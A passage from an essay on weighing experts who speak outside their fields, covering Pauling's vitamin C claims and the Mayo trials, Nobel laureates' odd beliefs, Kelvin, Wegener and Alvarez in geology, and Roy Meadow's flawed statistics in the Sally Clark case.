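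Pauling objected that most of these patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought damaged the immune defences that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. He had raised this before the result, warning Moertel in a letter of August 1978 that a trial in such patients would not repeat Cameron's work. The Linus Pauling Institute also said the Mayo paper contained a factual error, because it gave the number of Vale of Leven patients who had received chemotherapy and radiation as 50, when only 4 had received chemotherapy and 20 radiation. But Pauling later treated the failure as support for his theory, because he had expected chemotherapy to weaken the effect. The trial's finding of no benefit couldn't show whether chemotherapy had blocked the vitamin's effect or the vitamin had never worked.

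The second Mayo trial enrolled 100 patients with advanced colorectal cancer who had never had chemotherapy, most of them in good general condition. In their 1976 manuscript, Pauling and Cameron had claimed a sevenfold gain in survival for colon cancer. *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985) reports no advantage in either survival or time before the disease progressed. A trial of this size might miss a small benefit, but it would be very unlikely to miss one close to what Pauling and Cameron had claimed. The Mayo team attributed the original result to "case-selection bias", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Linus Pauling Stands By His Claim* (1985).

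Pauling told reporters that he couldn't comment on the details because he hadn't seen the paper, and he called it unprofessional of the team not to have sent it. He had some reason to be angry. Richards (1991) recounts that Moertel had promised him a copy shortly before publication, but it arrived on publication day, three days after the press got theirs. By April he was writing to the journal's editor about a "fraudulent paper" and a "conspiracy to suppress the truth". By the following year his claim had become milder. In *A proposition* (Pauling and Moertel, 1986), a published debate, he argued that vitamin C alongside conventional therapy improves most patients' general health, lengthens survival somewhat and greatly helps a few. The Mayo trials are much weaker evidence against this claim than against a fourfold gain.

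### Infusions

Some researchers think the Mayo trials were unfair to Pauling because Moertel gave vitamin C only by mouth, whereas Cameron had begun treatment with infusions. Pauling didn't raise this point in his 1979 rebuttal. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* attributes Cameron's and Moertel's different results to the method of delivery, because a high oral dose raises the level of vitamin C in the blood far less than a high intravenous dose. Laboratory work then suggested that at very high concentrations vitamin C produces enough hydrogen peroxide around a tumour to kill cancer cells. *Pharmacological ascorbate as a novel therapeutic strategy to enhance cancer immunotherapy* traces a new wave of cancer research on the vitamin to these findings, in the early 2000s.

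This means the Mayo trials did not rule out every use of vitamin C against cancer, but it lends much less support to what Pauling claimed. Cameron's infusions lasted ten days at most and the rest of the treatment was oral, so a trial of repeated high-dose infusions tests a different regimen. It also tests a different mechanism, because Pauling thought the vitamin strengthened the body's resistance, not that it poisoned the tumour. If infusions turn out to help, Pauling will have been right that vitamin C was worth studying but wrong about how to use it and why it works.

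The infusion theory also depends on Cameron's patients having benefited, which his choice of controls leaves in doubt. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* raises the possibility that his patients were at risk of vitamin C deficiency, in which case ordinary doses might have done them some good.

### Doctors and customers

Doctors turned against Pauling's book on colds almost at once. He recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that he had expected them to be grateful for fewer patients with colds, but that *The Medical Letter* attacked him within about a month. *Cure for all ills?*, Tyrrell's (1977) review of the sequel in the *British Medical Journal*, began by praising Pauling's tremendous achievements as a chemist. Doctors remained sceptical. In a 1990 survey of Dutch general practitioners that Hemilä cites, 20% thought vitamin C worked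 against colds and 47% thought homeopathy did. If Hemilä is right about the later trials, these doctors underrated vitamin C, and it is hard to think of evidence that would justify ranking it below homeopathy.

It is less clear that doctors discounted Pauling because he was a chemist. A few physicians had recommended vitamin C for colds since the 1930s, and some early controlled trials had suggested that it helped, but mainstream doctors ignored them too. In his letter, Herbert asked for a double-blind study, not medical credentials. Doctors probably resisted mostly because they didn't believe the claim, whoever made it.

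The same history suggests that the public was responding to Pauling's name. Physicians had made the claim for three decades without creating a craze, but when Pauling, a famous chemist, made it, his book became a bestseller. US production of vitamin C rose about 31%, from 8.9 million pounds in 1969 to 11.7 million in 1971. At the growth rate of the 1960s, it would have risen about 12%. Imports for the first eleven months of 1971 were about 160% higher than in the same months of 1970. The Food and Drug Administration, alarmed by the new fashion for large doses, proposed to require prescriptions for them, but gave up after members of Congress received more mail about the proposal than about anything except the Vietnam War.

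These customers didn't have to believe Pauling completely. Vitamin C was cheap and seemed harmless, so someone who gave his claim a one-in-four chance of being true might still reasonably buy a bottle. According to Pauling, some doctors told patients that it wouldn't hurt and might help. Sales figures are therefore evidence that people acted on his advice, but don't measure how much weight they gave it.

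The same goes for the estimate Cameron heard on CBS news that 100,000 American cancer patients were taking the vitamin. Most of them may have added it to their treatment. Taking vitamin C instead of a treatment that works is far riskier. Pauling's wife, Ava Helen, took a risk of this kind. After surgery for stomach cancer in 1976, she took large doses of vitamin C in place of the chemotherapy or radiation her doctors recommended, according to Oregon State University's *Later Years*. She was well for five years and died when the cancer returned in 1981. Her case can't settle whether the decision helped or harmed her, but it does suggest that Pauling was sincere.

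Ballantyne writes that makers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign and grew rich from it, but he cites no source and gives no amounts. The companies had a motive, and the health food industry urged its customers to protest against the proposed prescription rule. But the 1976 cancer manuscript lists only the Secretary of State for Scotland and a charitable foundation as funders, and Pauling's book on colds came from his regular textbook publisher. A listener who dismissed Pauling as a paid salesman in 1971 would have been guessing.

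### Shockley, Mullis and Montagnier

William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the invention of the transistor and later promoted eugenics and racist theories about intelligence. These subjects belong to genetics and psychology, and most scientists rejected his views. Skeptical Inquirer's *The Nobel Disease* (2020), an editorial, recalls that he tried to get the US National Academy of Sciences to publish his theories and that he had certain rights there as a member. Pauling had himself contributed the 1976 cancer paper to the Academy's journal. In both cases, an honour earned in one field helped a scientist reach specialists in another without first persuading any of them.

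Kary Mullis won the 1993 chemistry prize for the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that laboratories use to detect tiny amounts of a virus. He denied that HIV causes AIDS, partly because the virus is barely detectable in people with the disease. AIDS researchers rejected this, but a layperson might easily have thought the inventor of the test was the right person to ask. His invention gave him authority on whether a sample contains a virus, but how a virus causes disease is a question for virologists and immunologists. Mullis also believed in astrology and doubted that humans were changing the climate, but his listeners could more easily see that those subjects were outside his field.

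Luc Montagnier's errors are hard to explain by distance from his field. He shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering HIV. The next year he claimed that DNA from bacteria and viruses gives off radio waves that leave a lasting structure in water, even after the DNA has been diluted away. He published this without peer review in a journal he had founded. He later linked vaccines to autism and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, promoted the idea that the virus had been deliberately created in a laboratory. Radio waves belong to physics, but the origin of a virus was within his own field, and other virologists rejected his claim about it. Listeners who discounted Montagnier only when he spoke outside virology would have given that claim full weight.

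### "Nobel disease"

People call this pattern Nobel disease, which implies that winning the prize causes it. The best-known account, *The Nobel Disease* (Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2020), collects examples of laureates with strange beliefs, including all four of the men above. Basterfield and colleagues want only to know whether great scientific ability protects people from irrational beliefs, and a handful of clear cases is enough to show that it doesn't always. They say it is unclear whether laureates are more prone to such errors than other scientists, and that the data to settle the question probably don't exist.

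More than 600 people have won science Nobels. Hansson (2020) puts the share with strange beliefs at 2.7%, or 16 or 17 people in 600, and thinks this isn't especially high given how common such beliefs are in society. The true share could be a good deal higher, because the figure counts only laureates whose odd opinions became well known, and nobody has checked what the others believed. To find out whether the prize made any difference, researchers would also need the same information about similar scientists who never won, and few people record ordinary scientists' views on subjects like telepathy.

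The prize might also do more to change who gets heard than what people believe. The biologist Paul Nurse, who shared the 2001 prize in medicine, noticed that journalists then began to take him seriously on subjects he knew little about. Age is another possible explanation. Pauling was 69 when his book on colds came out. Hansson quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that older scientists can become administrators, keep doing mediocre work in their own field, or move into fields they haven't mastered. Rees thinks the last is all too common.

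To judge how far to discount laureates who speak outside their fields, a listener needs to know how often they make true claims there as well as false ones. Collections of laureates' strange beliefs leave out the true claims, so even a complete collection wouldn't be enough. Pauling's campaign against nuclear weapons testing is a better example of his speaking outside chemistry, and nobody lists it among those strange beliefs. In 1958 he sent the United Nations a petition against testing signed by 11,021 scientists, and five years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union brought a limited test ban into force. A chemist has no special competence in arms control, but the campaign won Pauling the Peace Prize.

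## Three outsiders in the earth sciences: Kelvin, Wegener and Alvarez

Geology allows a fairer comparison than a list of laureates' mistakes, because three famous outsiders made large claims in it and later evidence has gone against only one of them. Of the three, geologists deferred only to the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the Earth was at most a few hundred million years old, less than a tenth of its real age. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener said correctly that continents move, though he was wrong about what moves them and how fast. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that an object from space caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, and most specialists now agree with him.

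### Kelvin's calculation

In the mid-nineteenth century, many British geologists followed Charles Lyell in explaining mountains and valleys by slow processes acting over practically unlimited time. In *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, Kelvin recalled asking one of them, Andrew Ramsay, in 1867 whether geological history could have lasted 10 billion years. Ramsay said yes, and added that he was as incapable of understanding the physicists' reasons for a limit as Kelvin was of understanding the geologists' reasons for having none. Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly well if he gave his mind to it.

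Kelvin had a good objection to unlimited geological time. Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be escaping from the Earth. In an 1865 paper, *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted*, he calculated that at the present rate, the heat lost over 20 billion years would be more than enough to melt a mass of rock as big as the planet. The Earth's crust could not have stayed much as it is now while losing that much heat.

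Three years earlier, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he had used the same escaping heat to estimate the Earth's age. He assumed that the Earth was once molten, solidified at a roughly uniform temperature, and has had a cool surface ever since. The outermost rock cools first. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so the steepness measured today shows how long the Earth has been cooling. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to finding a roast turkey in the freezer and working out from the temperatures just under its skin how long it has been there.

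For a solid that cools in this way, the time elapsed is

t = T² / (πκG²)

where T is the starting temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth, and κ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature changes spread through it. Kelvin took T as 7,000°F and G as one degree for every 50 feet. With a diffusivity of 400 square feet a year, the formula gives about 98 million years.

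Because the formula squares T and G, small changes in either make a large difference to the age. At a starting temperature of 10,000°F, the age rises to 200 million years. Kelvin knew that his data were poor and allowed for any age between 20 million and 400 million years.

Kelvin also had a separate argument from the Sun. The only plausible source of its energy that he knew of was gravity, which would have released heat as the matter that formed the Sun fell together. This could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. American Scientist suggests that the agreement between the two figures made him more confident in both. That would normally be reasonable, but his calculation for the Sun left out nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered, and the main flaw in his calculation for the Earth was the assumption of a rigid interior with the same properties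 throughout.

Better data later made Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age less accurate. In the 1890s the physicist Carl Barus, working in a laboratory set up by the geologist Clarence King, found that a typical basalt melts below 1,200°C. Kelvin had used about 3,870°C. In his own account, published in Scientific American as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin noted that this correction alone would reduce his estimate from 100 million years to a little under 10 million. King allowed for the fact that high pressure raises the melting point, and arrived at 24 million. Kelvin largely agreed with him, and by 1897 thought the true figure was between 20 million and 40 million, probably much nearer 20.

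Kelvin's range for the Earth's age had shrunk to a twentieth of its original width, and the real age, about 4.5 billion years, was further outside it than before. According to American Scientist, repeating the calculation with his assumptions and today's best values for the temperatures and the properties of rock still gives an answer between 24 million and 96 million years.

### Why geologists gave way

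Burchfield (1975) writes in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* that most geologists ignored Kelvin's chronology for several years, then accepted it one by one, and by the end of the century had adopted 100 million years as their own estimate of the Earth's age. In the familiar story, which *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* sets out to correct, geologists opposed Kelvin almost unanimously.

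Archibald Geikie, who directed the Geological Survey in Scotland and was a friend of Kelvin's, was the first convert Kelvin acknowledged. In 1868 Geikie collected measurements of erosion from around the world and concluded that it was much faster than geologists had believed. Scotland's valleys, for instance, didn't need unlimited time to form. But his measurements didn't give an age for the Earth, and he took the figure of 100 million years from Kelvin and from James Croll, a self-taught physicist who had already accepted Kelvin's argument about cooling.

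Geologists had some good reasons to listen to Kelvin. He was right that the Earth's past is finite, and few of them had tried to measure it. John Phillips, who had tried, estimated in 1860 that the known layers of sediment had taken about 96 million years to form. He based this on the rate at which the Ganges carries mud, and he warned that it was very uncertain. But he published it before Kelvin's paper on cooling, so its agreement with Kelvin's estimate gave Kelvin some independent support.

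Much of the later agreement with Kelvin was weaker evidence because it was not independent. Burchfield finds that many investigators assumed from the start that Kelvin must be about right and interpreted their own data accordingly. Others cited Geikie as an independent authority on the Earth's age for nearly a quarter of a century before he published any calculation of his own. A geologist who looked up Kelvin, Geikie and Croll would have found three eminent men giving the same figure, and might not have noticed that Geikie and Croll had taken it from Kelvin.

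The prestige of physics also did much to make people defer to Kelvin. Thomas Huxley, a biologist, defended the geologists in 1869 but couldn't answer Kelvin's physics, and argued instead that evolution could fit into whatever time geology allowed. Kelvin's friend and fellow physicist Peter Guthrie Tait replied that geologists couldn't argue on the same level as physicists. He compared most of their opinions to the "beetle-hunting" stage of a science and thought 10 to 15 million years was ample for the Earth's geological history. Mark Twain later mocked this deference, writing that since Kelvin was the highest living authority in science, everyone had better accept his view.

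Kelvin's audience discounted him too little because of the standing of physics as a whole. Physics had earned its reputation on problems where physicists could state the conditions exactly, and Kelvin's admirers extended that reputation to his work on the Earth, whose interior nobody had seen. Burchfield describes Kelvin's knowledge of most of geology as "rudimentary at best" and says that he pointedly ignored the geologists' evidence on this question.

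Geologists began to resist when Kelvin lowered his figure to 24 million years. By then they had fitted the history of the rocks into 100 million years, so they had their own estimate to compare with his. Dawson, a geologist writing in 1893, complained that Kelvin had first given them credit at the bank of time and then "suddenly put up the shutters", paying back less than a fifth of what he owed. The American geologist W. J. McGee concluded that the uncertainties were so large that the Earth might be anything from 10 million to 5 trillion years old. That range includes the correct age but is too wide to be much use.

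### John Perry looks inside the Earth

In 1894 Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, used Kelvin's figure for the age of the Earth to argue against natural selection in an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. This annoyed John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant. When friends had earlier asked Perry to examine the calculation, he had told them it was hopeless to expect an error in Kelvin's mathematics. After Salisbury's address, he examined Kelvin's assumptions instead.

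In Kelvin's model, the cooled outer layer thickens with time because heat from below reaches it slowly. Perry pointed out that if heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior can keep heating the outer rock, so the steep rise in temperature with depth lasts much longer. If the interior conducted heat ten times as well as the crust, for example, the Earth could be 56 times as old as Kelvin had said.

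Heat could also travel by convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks. American Scientist reports that if the outer 50 kilometres of the Earth are solid and everything below churns freely, the temperatures measured near the surface fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

Perry questioned whether Kelvin could set a maximum age for the Earth, since other conditions inside it were possible and would give a very different answer. He didn't claim to know the age himself. Tait replied, correctly, that Perry had no data to show that his conditions were the real ones, but Kelvin had none for his own either. In a letter, Kelvin conceded that underground heat alone might allow 4,000 million years. He thought the Sun's age still ruled this out, and said he would be "exceedingly frightened" to meet Geikie with only 20 million years to offer him.

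Kelvin's published reply dealt mainly with conduction. A colleague had heated samples of five rocks and Kelvin had begun his own experiments, but neither found that hot rock conducts heat better than cool rock. This was a reasonable answer to one of Perry's suggestions, but it didn't address convection, because small laboratory samples can't show whether the Earth's interior flows over millions of years.

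Kelvin knew that a seemingly solid substance can flow given enough time. He liked to demonstrate this by placing corks under a layer of shoemaker's wax and bullets on top. After a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk. Perry mentioned the same kind of wax when he wrote to Kelvin about the Earth, apparently without effect.

According to American Scientist, Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would have barely changed if he had included the heat that radioactivity produces within the Earth, although many people still think he went wrong because he didn't know about it. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from about the outermost 100 kilometres, roughly 5% of the mantle's volume, so heat produced deeper down would not have affected his figure. Radioactivity mattered mainly because it gave scientists a way to date rocks directly.

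Kelvin's mistake was in what he assumed about the Earth's interior, not in the theory of heat, where he was as expert as anyone alive. Geologists had trouble finding the mistake because they couldn't check his work on their own, and the man who did find it was another outsider. A public reply from specialists in the field is a limited safeguard if the outsider's argument relies on methods they don't know well.

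Chamberlin's 1899 reply, *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*, showed that a geologist could still challenge Kelvin's assumptions. Chamberlin questioned whether the Earth had ever been a white-hot liquid, as Kelvin's calculation required. If it had formed gradually from falling meteorites, each might have lost most of its heat before the next arrived. Chamberlin thanked Kelvin for ending geologists' "reckless drafts on the bank of time", but warned them against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

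### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener had a doctorate in astronomy and made his career in meteorology and polar exploration. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart, and he expanded the argument into a book three years later.

Others had noticed before Wegener that South America and Africa would fit together, so he looked for evidence that they had once been joined. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that lived in fresh or brackish water, have been found only in southern Africa and South America. Fossil leaves of the plant *Glossopteris* occur across the southern continents and in India. Some rock formations break off at one side of the Atlantic and seem to resume on the other. Wegener compared this to a torn newspaper. If the edges match, the pieces may belong together, but if the lines of print also run across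 the tear, there is little doubt that they do.

Geologists usually explained the fossils by land bridges that had sunk beneath the ocean. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the material beneath, so a bridge the size of a continent could not simply sink. This was a strong objection, and it was based on ideas geologists already accepted.

Wegener's evidence about climate was closer to his own subject, meteorology. Rocks of about the same age in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia show marks left by ice sheets, though some of these places are now in the tropics. The pattern made sense if these lands had once lain together near the South Pole. If they had always been where they are today, ice would have had to cover land near the equator while swampy forests grew in the north.

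Wegener's explanation of what moved the continents was much weaker. He suggested the pull of the tides and a slight push away from the poles caused by the Earth's rotation. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too small to push continents through the solid ocean floor.

Wegener also believed that the drift could be measured. He compared estimates of longitude made on expeditions to Greenland since 1823 and concluded that Greenland was moving away from Europe by about 10 to 30 metres a year. The real rate is about two centimetres a year. The early expeditions had worked out longitude from the position of the Moon, and small errors in their observations were enough to create the apparent movement.

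Other objections were more about Wegener than about continents. The British geologist Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener was advocating a cause, not seeking the truth. At a symposium in New York in 1926, the Yale palaeontologist Charles Schuchert said it was wrong for a stranger to the facts to generalize from them. Rollin Chamberlin, the son of the geologist who had answered Kelvin, repeated a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting the last seventy years of geology and starting again.

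Wegener's background in meteorology can explain only part of geologists' resistance to drift, because the idea also fared badly when geologists proposed it. Frank Taylor, an American geologist, published a similar idea in 1910 and made little impression. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist who knew the southern rocks extremely well, defended drift for years without persuading most of his colleagues in the north. Arthur Holmes, a leading British geologist, suggested around 1930 that convection beneath the crust could carry the continents along, which was much closer to the truth than any mechanism Wegener had offered.

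The lack of a workable force was a reason to doubt Wegener's explanation, but a weaker reason to doubt that the continents had moved. Geologists had accepted that ice ages happened while still arguing about the cause. They could have treated drift the same way, as possible but badly explained, and some did. Those who dismissed Wegener's evidence from fossils and ancient ice sheets because his proposed forces were inadequate discounted him too much.

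Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, before anyone could have made the measurements that changed most geologists' minds. In the 1950s, researchers in Britain studied the faint magnetism that rocks acquire when they form, which records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at that place and time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different tracks for the position of the magnetic pole, but the tracks largely matched when researchers assumed the Atlantic had once been closed. Patrick Blackett, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, was one of the leaders of this work.

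Harry Hess, an American geologist, suggested that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if Hess was right, the floor on each side of a ridge should carry matching stripes of magnetized rock. By 1966 surveys of the ocean floor had found strikingly symmetrical stripes, and within a few years most geologists had accepted that the continents move. The continents ride on plates that include the ocean floor, so they don't have to plough through it, as Wegener thought they did.

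Kelvin's assumption of a rigid Earth may have delayed the acceptance of continental drift. According to an article in American Scientist, if scientists had understood Perry in 1895, they would already have known that the apparently solid interior flows, and would have found it hard to insist that continents can't move. That is plausible, but a flowing interior would have removed only one objection. Geologists would still have needed evidence such as the magnetic stripes to show that the continents had moved.

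### The Alvarezes and the end of the Cretaceous

Luis Alvarez won the 1968 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on subatomic particles. In the 1970s his son Walter, a geologist, was studying limestone near Gubbio in Italy, where a layer of clay about a centimetre thick separates the last Cretaceous rocks from those above. Tiny marine fossils that are abundant below the clay almost all vanish above it. Walter wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form.

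Luis suggested measuring the clay's iridium. This metal is very rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, whose dust settles on the Earth at a fairly steady rate. The more iridium the clay contained, the longer it would have taken to build up. Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, nuclear chemists at Berkeley, made the measurements.

The Alvarez group found far more iridium than a steady fall of cosmic dust could explain. Levels rose to about 30 times normal at Gubbio, and to about 160 times normal in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand at the same boundary. The group considered a nearby exploding star, but that should also have left a form of plutonium, which they didn't find. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block sunlight, stopping photosynthesis and starving the animals that depended on plants.

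Many palaeontologists resisted, partly for good reasons. Iridium could show that something had hit the Earth but not that it had killed the dinosaurs. In Montana, the highest dinosaur bones then known lay about three metres below the boundary, which suggested that the animals had died out before the impact. Ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, seemed to have disappeared gradually.

In 1982 the palaeontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained why a sudden extinction can look gradual. Fossils are scarce, so the last known fossil of a species is usually older than its last living member. The rarer the species, the larger this gap tends to be. If a hundred species died on the same day, their last known fossils would still be scattered through the rock below the layer formed that day. This implied that a longer search should close the gaps, and it often did. Peter Ward at first thought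 that the ammonites of northern Spain had died out early, but he later found them much closer to the boundary.

The two sides also insulted each other. The palaeontologist Robert Bakker called the impact theorists arrogant and said they knew next to nothing about how real animals live and become extinct. Luis Alvarez told a newspaper in 1988 that palaeontologists were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. Tait had aimed much the same insult at geologists in 1869, and it was irrelevant to the evidence both times.

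Other laboratories soon found iridium at the boundary in many more places, including rocks that had formed on land. They also found quartz grains with damage of a kind known from impact craters and nuclear test sites. In 1991 a group led by Alan Hildebrand identified the likely crater, a buried structure about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico. Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, geophysicists looking for oil, had reported it as a possible crater ten years earlier, but few people working on the extinction had noticed. Dating later showed that the crater formed at the time of the boundary, about 66 million years ago.

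Scientists still disagree about how much volcanoes contributed to the extinction. Enormous eruptions in western India, whose lava now forms the Deccan Traps, began before the impact and continued after it. Teams have dated the largest pulses differently, so it is unclear how much of the gas came out before the extinction. Most specialists think the impact was the main cause. Some think the eruptions had already weakened life in the oceans and on land, and a small minority still think the eruptions were the main cause.

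### Telling them apart at the time

A geologist in 1869, 1926 or 1981 had to decide how much weight to give an outsider without knowing whether the outsider would turn out to be right. Three cases are too few to establish how often a particular sign accompanies being right, but they can show which signs would have misled the geologist.

The prestige of physics would have been little help in judging who was right. Kelvin and Alvarez both had it, and so did Jeffreys when he argued against drift. Physicists' standing in geology seems to have been about as high when they were wrong as when they were right, which would put its likelihood ratio, in the sense used earlier, close to one. Their prestige did get them a hearing, which Wegener found much harder to get.

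A new measurement is not a reliable sign that an outsider is right. The iridium was the strongest part of Alvarez's case, but Wegener's main new measurement, the speed of Greenland, was the weakest part of his. The fossil and glacial evidence he had collected from other people's work held up well. Barus's careful melting experiments took Kelvin further from the truth. The value of a measurement depends largely on whether other people can repeat it and on how many assumptions lie between it and the conclusion. Any suitably equipped laboratory could test a piece of boundary clay, whereas Kelvin had to make assumptions about the whole planet to get from the temperature in a mine to the age of the Earth.

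Alvarez also had a geologist as a partner, his son Walter, who had chosen the site, asked the original question, and could tell him what the clay might mean. Kelvin's supporter Geikie was just as much an insider, but he accepted the physics without being able to check it. An insider's support therefore counts for more if he has tested the part of the argument that the outsider is least qualified to judge. Even so, Walter was not a specialist in dinosaurs, and his support couldn't settle why they died.

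The best way to tell Alvarez from Kelvin was probably by their predictions. If an asteroid had hit the Earth, there should be iridium at the boundary in places nobody had yet sampled, and perhaps a very large crater. Other scientists could look for both, and a few years of finding no more iridium would have badly damaged the theory. Kelvin gave geologists nothing similar to look for. His estimate of the Earth's age conflicted with their evidence once he had cut it to 24 million years, but he treated this as a problem for them. Wegener made a clear prediction about Greenland's drift that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, so an observer who judged him by that test alone would have rejected a true theory.

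Audiences would have done better to divide each claim into parts and ask which parts the speaker was qualified to judge. Alvarez's group deserved a great deal of trust on the iridium and much less on the dinosaurs. Wegener deserved a hearing on ancient climates, but very little trust on the forces that move continents. Kelvin deserved full trust on how a uniform solid cools, but not on whether the Earth is a uniform solid.

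This is easier in hindsight, but geologists in the 1860s did have relevant knowledge. Burchfield notes that most of them thought only a molten interior could explain volcanoes, earthquakes and the rise of mountains, and that they argued with Kelvin about this. They wrongly pictured a thin crust over an ocean of lava, but they had good evidence that the interior was not simply rigid. Nobody used that evidence to question Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age until 1895.

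## Roy Meadow's statistics at the trial of Sally Clark

On 9 November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Sir Roy Meadow, a distinguished paediatrician, had told the jurors that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The jurors had to decide at the end of the trial and couldn't consult anyone who hadn't given evidence, whereas geologists had decades to find out that Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth.

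Infant death falls within paediatrics, so the jurors had little reason to think that Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, was speaking outside his field. But the figure was statistical, and he later admitted that he had a limited understanding of statistics.

### Two deaths

Sally Clark's son Christopher died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and his brother Harry in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Clark, R v* (2003) describes how the medical case against her developed. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined both boys, first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After examining Harry, he concluded that the baby had been shaken to death. He then re-examined Christopher's samples and decided that his death had been unnatural too.

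Nobody had noticed any sign of abuse while the boys were alive, so the case depended on the medical evidence, which was weak in places. Williams had reported bleeding in Harry's retinas, but shortly before the trial another prosecution expert accepted that this was almost certainly the result of an error in preparing the slides. Meadow told the jury that neither boy had died naturally. Two other prosecution experts and some of the defence's experts would have recorded the cause of both deaths as "unascertained".

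Doctors call a baby's sudden death a cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), when they can find no cause. Most of the doctors at the trial agreed that the boys' deaths were not typical cot deaths, but they disagreed about whether the findings were enough to show that somebody had killed the boys.

### Squaring 1 in 8,543

Meadow took his figure from a government-funded study of sudden infant deaths that was about to appear, and for which he was writing the preface. The researchers had estimated the risk of cot death for families with different combinations of three factors: the mother's age, a smoker in the household, and no wage earner. None of these counted against the Clarks. For families like theirs, the estimated risk was 1 in 8,543. To get the chance of two cot deaths, Meadow multiplied this by itself:

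1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849

Meadow added that, with about 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, two cot deaths in a family like the Clarks' would happen by chance about once in a hundred years.

This multiplication is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that a first cot death in a family makes a second no more likely. The general rule is

P(two cot deaths) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

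Unlike two rolls of a die, two cot deaths in a family may not be independent, because brothers share parents and a home. If a first cot death made a second ten times as likely, the chance of both would be about 1 in 7.3 million. If it raised the risk of a second to 1 in 100, the chance of both would be about 1 in 850,000.

The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said in a public statement that nobody had shown the deaths to be independent, and that there were strong reasons to think they were not, since unknown genetic or environmental factors might make some families more prone to cot death. Treating the deaths as independent probably caused a very large error, which made them look more suspicious than they were.

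Meadow's "once in a hundred years" figure was also flawed because he applied a risk estimated for families with none of the three factors to all births in the country, including those in families at higher risk.

Meadow's mistake was only partly that he strayed outside his field. Whether cot deaths run in families is partly a medical question, which a paediatrician is well placed to consider. A statistician would have known that the calculation depended on the answer. In Ballantyne's terms the question was hybridized, but Meadow treated the calculation as simple arithmetic.

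### From a rare event to a guilty mother

Even if the figure had been right, it would have been the chance that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to cot death. The jurors needed to know how likely it was that Clark was innocent, given that two babies had died. Treating the first probability as if it were the second is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Some newspapers made this mistake, reporting a 1 in 73 million chance that the deaths were accidental.

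As the Royal Statistical Society pointed out, two murders in one family are also very unlikely. Since both babies had died, the jury had to compare the explanations. If two cot deaths and two murders were the only possibilities, the comparison would be

odds of murder = (frequency of double murders ÷ frequency of double cot deaths) × likelihood ratio of the medical findings

Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, examined the first part of this comparison. His *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004) is usually cited for an estimate of between 4.5 and 9 double cot deaths for every double murder. If all we know is that two babies died in one of these ways, the probability of murder is 10% at a ratio of 9 to 1 and about 18% at 4.5 to 1.

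These estimates are rough, because double murders are so rare that a few misclassified deaths would change the ratio considerably, and some recorded cot deaths may be undetected murders. But any ratio in this range leads to a very different conclusion from Meadow's figure. To make guilt 99% probable, the medical findings would have to be about 450 to 900 times as likely if Clark had killed both boys as if both had died naturally. Unmistakable injuries might provide evidence that strong, but it is hard to believe that these findings did, since experts on both sides would have recorded the deaths as unascertained.

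The philosopher Neven Sesardic thinks the statisticians who criticized the trial made serious mistakes of their own, and objects that the lawyers never argued the case as a choice between two cot deaths and two murders. His objection is reasonable, since the boys might have died of an undiagnosed illness, or only one might have died naturally. This limits what we can infer about Clark from Hill's ratio, but it weakens Meadow's figure at least as much, because that figure also treated both deaths as cot deaths. The Court of Appeal noted that the jury had to return a separate verdict on each boy, and that 1 in 73 million became irrelevant once jurors decided that either death had another cause.

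Harry was born while his parents were taking part in Care of Next Infant, a programme that supports parents who have lost a baby to cot death. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reports that a later study of families in the programme found that second and third sudden deaths were rare but mostly natural. The Court of Appeal thought the programme would be wasted effort if the chance of two cot deaths were 1 in 73 million. That isn't quite right, because even on Meadow's assumptions, a family that had lost one baby would face a risk of 1 in 8,543 with the next. But that risk would be no higher than before the first death, so the programme would have no reason to single out bereaved families.

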